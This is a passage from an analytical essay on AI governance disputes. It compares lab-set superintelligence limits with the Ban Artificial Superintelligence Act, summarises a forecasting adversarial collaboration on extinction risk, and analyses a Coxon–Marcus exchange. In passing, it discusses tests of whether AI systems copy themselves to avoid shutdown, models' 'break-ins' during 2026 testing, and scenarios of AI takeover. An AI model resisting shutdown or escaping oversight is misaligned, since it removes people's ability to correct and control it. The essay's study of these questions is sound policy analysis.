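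Companies' spending may be a better guide to the policies they want than their statements are. When OpenAI published policy ideas in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the proposals on auditing and incident reporting were good. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that lobbies for industry-friendly policies and whose biggest donor has been OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

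### Two proposals for who sets the limits

In November 2026, Brockman and Sam Altman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

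The leading companies had been saying for months that they could not slow down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that nobody competed. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the means to slow development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That month Altman also suggested an international body to govern the laboratories, with the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind as one model (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

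A promise alone does not solve this problem, because each company would still gain by breaking it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the November proposal does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act two months earlier. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they summarise it as a ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules.

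| | Altman and Brockman's proposal | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The laboratories, by agreement | Congress for superintelligence, a new department for other advanced AI |
| What developers must do | Show adequate safeguards before passing each limit | Never build superintelligence; get federal approval before deploying other advanced AI |
| Who checks | Unspecified | The department, with advice from a board of experts |
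| Penalty | Unspecified | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Where it applies | Wherever laboratories agree | The United States, which would also seek agreements abroad |

Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But under their proposal, the laboratories make the agreement and society has no defined way to change it. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a paper by historians in Issues in Science and Technology, examines early nuclear weapons, the biotechnology of the 1970s and forensic tools such as the polygraph. It concludes that self-policing by technical experts is never enough to earn public trust. Three cases are too few to support "never", but they suggest that Altman and Brockman's plan would need an outside authority.

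The Act gives the decision to elected politicians, but the department and the courts would make part of it. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and they would have to decide how broad that is. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models have that capacity. Read literally, the bill would ban existing systems because of what they might lead to, a very strong form of precaution.

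Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the Act faced long odds in a Republican Congress. People outside the United States would share the danger of a catastrophe but would have no vote on the Act. Neither plan gives a particular role to people whom AI has already harmed, although under the Act the Americans among them could at least vote for the politicians in charge.

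Some critics think that talk of superintelligence weakens democracy. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology, most from the year after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that their assumptions about the future leave less room for democratic decisions. People who believe that superintelligence is inevitable may see little point in voting on it. But a study of texts cannot show how voters responded, and three years later, warnings about superintelligence had helped to produce a bill that would let Congress forbid it.

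### What agreement on forecasts and values would leave

The burden of proof would matter much less if everyone accepted the same forecasts and agreed on how much weight to give each kind of harm. Its main use is to decide what happens when people cannot agree how likely a danger is. Most disputes over evidence would also become pointless, and nobody would need to ask whether a company's warning was honest. But a woman whose benefit had stopped might still want an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision, even if she and the welfare office agreed exactly how often its software makes mistakes.

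Disputes over who decides are the most likely to survive. One way to test such a dispute is to ask whether someone would still object if the laboratories adopted exactly the limit that Congress would have chosen. Someone who would still object thinks that companies have no right to set the limit, while someone who would not cared about where the limit was. The belief that companies have no such right is a value in the ordinary sense, but people who weigh every harm alike can still disagree about it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies have such power over the human future, and that question would remain even if those companies chose a better limit.

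Many people probably favour whichever body they expect to agree with them. Supporters of a ban might be less keen for Congress to decide if it voted to speed up AI development, and some companies might prefer regulators they can lobby. But even people who care only about results have a reason to care who decides, because whoever sets the first limit will probably also set the next one, and forecasts may have diverged again by then.

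## Which disagreements evidence can settle

Karin and Owen accept the same estimates, so no experiment can settle whether their regulator should fund the tests or the audits. Ruth and Karin disagree about a factual question, whether capable AI could cause mass death. Factual disputes can be as hard to settle as disputes about values, because the evidence may look the same whoever is right, or may arrive after the regulator has spent the money.

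### Four conditions

Evidence can settle a dispute in time to guide a decision if four conditions hold:

1. The sides expect different observations.
2. They would change their minds as they say they would.
3. The observation comes before the decision.
4. Getting the observation is not itself dangerous.

Evidence can help settle a disagreement only if the two sides expect different results. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 percentage points. Both are waiting to see whether an evaluator will catch an AI system copying itself to avoid shutdown. The table uses invented figures to show why their expectations about that test matter.

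| How likely they think it is | Result | Worried person's new belief | Sceptic's new belief | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | It happens | 30% | 1.5% | 28.5 |
| Both say 50% | It does not happen | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 |
| Worried person says 90%, sceptic 10% | It happens | 22% | 5.5% | 16.5 |
| Worried person says 90%, sceptic 10% | It does not happen | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 |

If both think the event has a 50% chance, the gap may grow or shrink, but on average it stays at 19 points. The average gap would also stay the same with other numbers, because a consistent person's current belief is already the average of the beliefs they might end up with. Two people who agree on how likely each result is therefore cannot expect the result to bring them closer on average. If they expect different results, one of them will be surprised, and in this example the gap shrinks either way.

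People can also be wrong about how they would react to evidence. Someone who once said that an Olympiad gold medal would prove that AI can reason may decide, after AI wins one, that the Olympiad only tests puzzle-solving. That might be an evasion, or they might have learned that the test was a poor one. It helps if people write down beforehand which result would change their view and by how much. Some people do change their minds. Anthropic, for example, did so when its experiments undermined its first explanation of its models' break-ins.

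Whether evidence comes in time depends on the decision. A finding due in 2030 is no use for next year's budget, but it could guide the budget for 2031. Timing matters most for choices that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. It matters less for an audit programme, which a regulator can cancel if it turns out to be useless.

### A hypothesis that nobody should test directly

Evidence about extinction is especially likely to come too late or to be dangerous to collect. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. Testing it directly would mean building an extremely powerful system and giving it a goal, and if the hypothesis is true, nobody would survive to use the result. They add that even indirect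 evidence usually requires someone to build powerful AI, which increases the danger if there is one.

They therefore ask whether theory could test the extinction argument instead, and they illustrate the difficulty with a rocket. Bob argues that Alice's rocket, which points straight at the Moon, will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test his argument, however accurate it is in other ways. A model for testing the extinction argument likewise has to include its subject. The AI system must be able to take apart almost anything around it and must have some way around its restrictions, such as making copies of itself. Some outcomes must represent extinction, and the model cannot reduce harm to a single action that the system may or may not take.

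A rigorous proof also requires experts to work out the system's best strategy and show that it is the best. They can do this for toy problems, but those lack the features the argument needs. The real world has those features, but nobody can work out the best strategy there. Kovarik and his co-authors conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it exists.

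That conclusion is too pessimistic for most policy decisions, because a proof is only one kind of evidence. Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model too complicated to solve can still be useful for experiments. Their hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimisation, but regulators need to know about the systems companies will build in the next few years. Researchers can test parts of the argument on existing models.

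Still, a weak model's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a much stronger one will behave. Even tests of existing models can do harm, as the break-ins of 2026 showed, though the danger depends partly on how carefully people run the tests.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that might settle the argument about extinction. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. A peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025.

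The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields) and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

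An "existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
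| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups barely moved towards each other. The sceptics' arguments explain less of the fall from 25% to 20% than it might seem. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

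According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups differed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The first is a forecast about capability and the others are mostly about causes, which fits the pattern in the podcast study. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming this century doesn't seem to explain it either.

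The groups were much closer on the risk of severe harm over a thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population, and very low well-being. This suggests that the sceptics were not relaxed about AI. They spread the danger over many centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. One sceptic called a 1% risk high. Another thought governments should respond in the same way whether the chance that AI kills 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, so evidence that closed the gap between the groups would not change the policy that person favoured.

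With only 11 people in each group, replacing one or two of them could have moved a median noticeably. The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the results don't show how much forecasters in general disagree.

### What an answer is worth

The participants' main task was to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their beliefs about the chance of catastrophe. Most would have answers by 2030. The researchers compared cruxes by their *value of information*, which is how far learning the answer is expected to move someone's belief.

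To give a sense of scale, they describe a participant who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some future event at 20%. If the event happens, their estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The estimate will therefore either fall by 18.8 points or rise by 4.7, and the average size of the change, weighted by probability, is about 7.5 points.

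An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would shift the same person's estimate by 37.5 points on average. By this simple measure, the event is worth a fifth as much as the oracle, but the measure undervalues certainty, which the oracle would provide. Measured by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, the event is worth about 5% as much as the oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues found that at least half the participants in each group had a question worth at least 5% to 10% as much as the oracle by their measure.

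A question can be informative to both groups without bringing them together, because the answer may move them in the same direction. The researchers therefore also calculated the *value of discrimination*, which measures how much an answer is expected to change the gap between two people. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without help. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer was expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, roughly 5%.

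That is a small reduction, though the Forecasting Research Institute points out that large ones may be impossible to find. If people knew of a single question that would probably end their disagreement, they would disagree less to begin with. The estimate also depends on how people predict they would react. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether people they respected would change their minds, so some participants might be swayed more by those people than by any test result.

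The groups mostly wanted different evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations of AI seeking power or to the development of lethal technologies. For the concerned group, the most informative questions were about progress in alignment research. Neither group found questions about AI's near-term economic effects, or about many of its capabilities, very informative. So by their own account, much of the progress that surprised forecasters between 2023 and 2026 should not have changed either group's views much.

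Most of the questions resolve in 2030. The question about copying and shutdown could resolve as yes earlier, but it can't resolve as no until its deadline passes. The testing incidents of 2026 don't clearly count as a yes, because the question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities. Even after 2030, the groups' short-term accuracy may not show whose estimate for 2100 to trust, since the institute's earlier tournament found almost no connection between short-term accuracy and estimates for 2100.

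None of this measures how far apart the two camps in AI policy are, because the institute recruited sceptics about catastrophe rather than people who put present harms first. It also did not ask the sceptics to choose between the two kinds of danger. Even if the gap closed entirely, people could still disagree about what a government should fund first.

### Whether the disagreement is too deep for argument

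The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that argument cannot resolve every dispute. On his account, people can argue productively only if they already share many beliefs and preferences, including ideas about how to settle a question. He calls a disagreement *deep* if it comes from a clash between these background commitments. How heated a disagreement is doesn't show whether it is deep, since people often refuse to give way out of stubbornness.

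One of Fogelin's examples was quotas meant to make up for past discrimination. People on both sides may agree about who got which jobs and still disagree about whether a group, as distinct from its members, can have a moral claim. Biased hiring software raises the same question.

Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that people often create common ground by arguing and investigating together, so they don't need it before they start. Richard Feldman objected in 2005 that two people who reach a stalemate can rationally resolve their disagreement by both suspending judgement. That advice is less useful for decisions about spending, because a regulator who suspends judgement about extinction still has to decide whether to pay for the tests.

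The adversarial collaboration seems at first to support Fogelin. Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans spread. The two groups also disagreed about how far to trust arguments with many steps.

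But both groups named findings that would shift their views, and they agreed that one of the best tests was whether an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. People who agree on a test share at least part of a method for settling their dispute. They may never converge, but their disagreement isn't deep in Fogelin's sense.

Some people, such as the journalist Josh Marshall, reject the method itself. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he objects to putting a number on the chance of extinction when nobody has a sound way to calculate it, so he could not take part in an exercise that measures how far a 25% belief would move. But he also thinks AI critics on the left dismiss the recent warnings too easily, partly because AI systems often do things their makers did not intend. He seems to respond to much the same evidence as the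 forecasters, but without assigning probabilities.

Disputes about values fit Fogelin's description better. Someone who counts every death equally may think that putting a government's own wrongs first shows too little care for the victims of a catastrophe. A better estimate of the risk won't settle that disagreement. Most people are probably less rigid, so Owen and Karin may still be able to bargain.

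### Jacob Coxon and Gary Marcus

An exchange from September 2026 illustrates these distinctions. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. When he resigned, he wrote in seven posts on X that superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He reported that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) quotes him as later telling the BBC that without a slowdown there was a "strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future".

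Within hours, Gary Marcus responded in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (2026). He called the posts a plausible first-hand account of dangerous thinking in two leading laboratories, but he disagreed about timing and thought Coxon had written too little about current harms. After Coxon repeated the warning to Anderson Cooper of CNN, Marcus replied at greater length in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). The table sorts their main claims into the six kinds.

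| Claim | Made by | Kind | The other's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon be superhuman and able to acquire real power | Coxon | Forecast | Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, but not soon |
| Without a slowdown, there is a strong chance that everyone dies soon | Coxon | Forecast, with an unstated causal premise | Marcus rejects it |
| Nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human | Marcus | Causes | Coxon's posts give no explanation |
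| Warnings of extinction bring AI companies more money and power | Marcus | Causes | Coxon says the fear is not a marketing stunt, which is a different point |
| The companies are gambling with people's lives | Coxon | Values | Marcus largely agrees |
| A warning about AI should say more about current harms | Marcus | Priorities | Coxon's posts do not discuss it |
| A temporary ban on improving models may be necessary | Coxon | Priorities | Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause |
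| A private company should not be launching this gamble | Coxon | Procedure | Marcus also wants outside regulation |
| AI researchers have little expertise in war or in how the world works | Marcus | Procedure | Coxon's posts do not discuss it |

None of the claims is mainly about definitions, but the word "all" in Marcus's title matters. He denies that AI will kill everyone, but in October he predicted that it would cause deaths and said that the White House's reliance on self-regulation was not enough, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. He and Coxon also agree about the present, since Coxon said that AI was not yet able to wipe out the world, as TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reports.

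Testimony may already have narrowed the disagreement over whether people building AI sincerely fear it. In 2023 Marcus signed the letter calling for a pause but not the extinction statement, and CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) quotes him asking why people who really believed in the danger were building AI at all. Coxon answers that question in his posts, saying that many people at OpenAI have not fully absorbed what is at stake, and that people at Anthropic feel they must win the race because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. Marcus now accepts that people in at least some of the companies sincerely hold these fears, and he finds it terrifying that they keep building AI.

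### Where Coxon and Marcus part

Marcus's root disagreement with Coxon would remain even if he accepted Coxon's timetable. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, someone would have to show how this leads to the "complete annihilation of the human species". He calls the attempt in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best he has seen, but weak and unconvincing.

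Suppose instead that Marcus came to believe a hostile superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but still expected it to be decades away. He would reject the date in Coxon's warning, but he could hardly keep calling the danger an absurd fantasy, and he would have a reason to want preparations. The dispute about whether extinction deserves serious attention is therefore mainly about whether a hostile superintelligence would cause it. Marcus disagrees that extinction could happen by 2030 both because he expects superintelligence to be decades away and because he doubts it would kill everyone, and either reason would be enough.

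The causal question is whether AI systems would try to take over and whether they could then kill everyone. Marcus doubts both, at least for systems likely to arrive soon, though he emphasizes the second more in his reply. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about similar questions. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) also treats it as unsettled whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

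It is hard to find an observation that would settle whether a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone. Both men expect AI to do serious damage, so a cyberattack that killed thousands would fit either view. Marcus is asking for an explanation of how extinction could happen more than for an event. Specialists in war, disease and infrastructure might provide a better test by examining the most plausible routes to extinction and looking for points where people could survive or fight back. Coxon would presumably expect some routes to remain plausible after that review, while Marcus would expect none to.

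Neither man has said what result of that kind would change his mind, though Marcus does sometimes say what evidence he lacks. When OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards AGI or might have no use outside mathematics. He could not tell because OpenAI had not explained its procedure or reported how often the system failed. That is a fairly clear request, but it concerns how capable AI is, not whether it could kill everyone. Coxon's forecast is hard to test because it applies only if development doesn't slow down. If governments imposed a ban and everyone survived, he could still have been right.

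Coxon and Marcus also differ on how soon they need evidence. Most of the forecasters' questions resolve in 2030, about when Coxon's colleagues fear that AI could have killed everyone. If they are right, the answers will come too late to inform a decision about a ban. Marcus expects superintelligence later, so he can wait for those answers. A panel of specialists could report much sooner, perhaps within a year.

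Nobody can safely test a whole route to extinction, and even the panel would carry some danger, because a convincing account of how to kill everyone could help someone who wanted to try. People who believe such a route exists therefore have a reason to stay vague, but anyone with no route in mind can use the same reason as an excuse. A government could let specialists with security clearance examine the details and publish only their verdict. Marcus would then have to trust the specialists, but they would at least have the expertise in war that he says AI researchers lack.

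Evidence is more likely to settle their dispute about timing. If Coxon is right, AI systems should be able to do almost any job in the next few years, including work whose results are hard to check. Marcus expects much slower progress. Evaluators can measure progress on models that companies are building anyway. Some results should come before 2030, though perhaps not before governments decide whether to impose a ban.

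Marcus's claim that extinction warnings enrich AI companies is probably the easiest to investigate, because the research would be safe and fairly quick. He writes that investors put in billions more every time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. Economists could check whether chipmakers' share prices or investment in AI companies rise more after prominent warnings than in similar weeks without one. They would have to allow for other news, such as the major mathematical results AI produced in September 2026. If they found no effect, Marcus would lose one argument against giving such warnings, but he would still think that Coxon was wrong about extinction.
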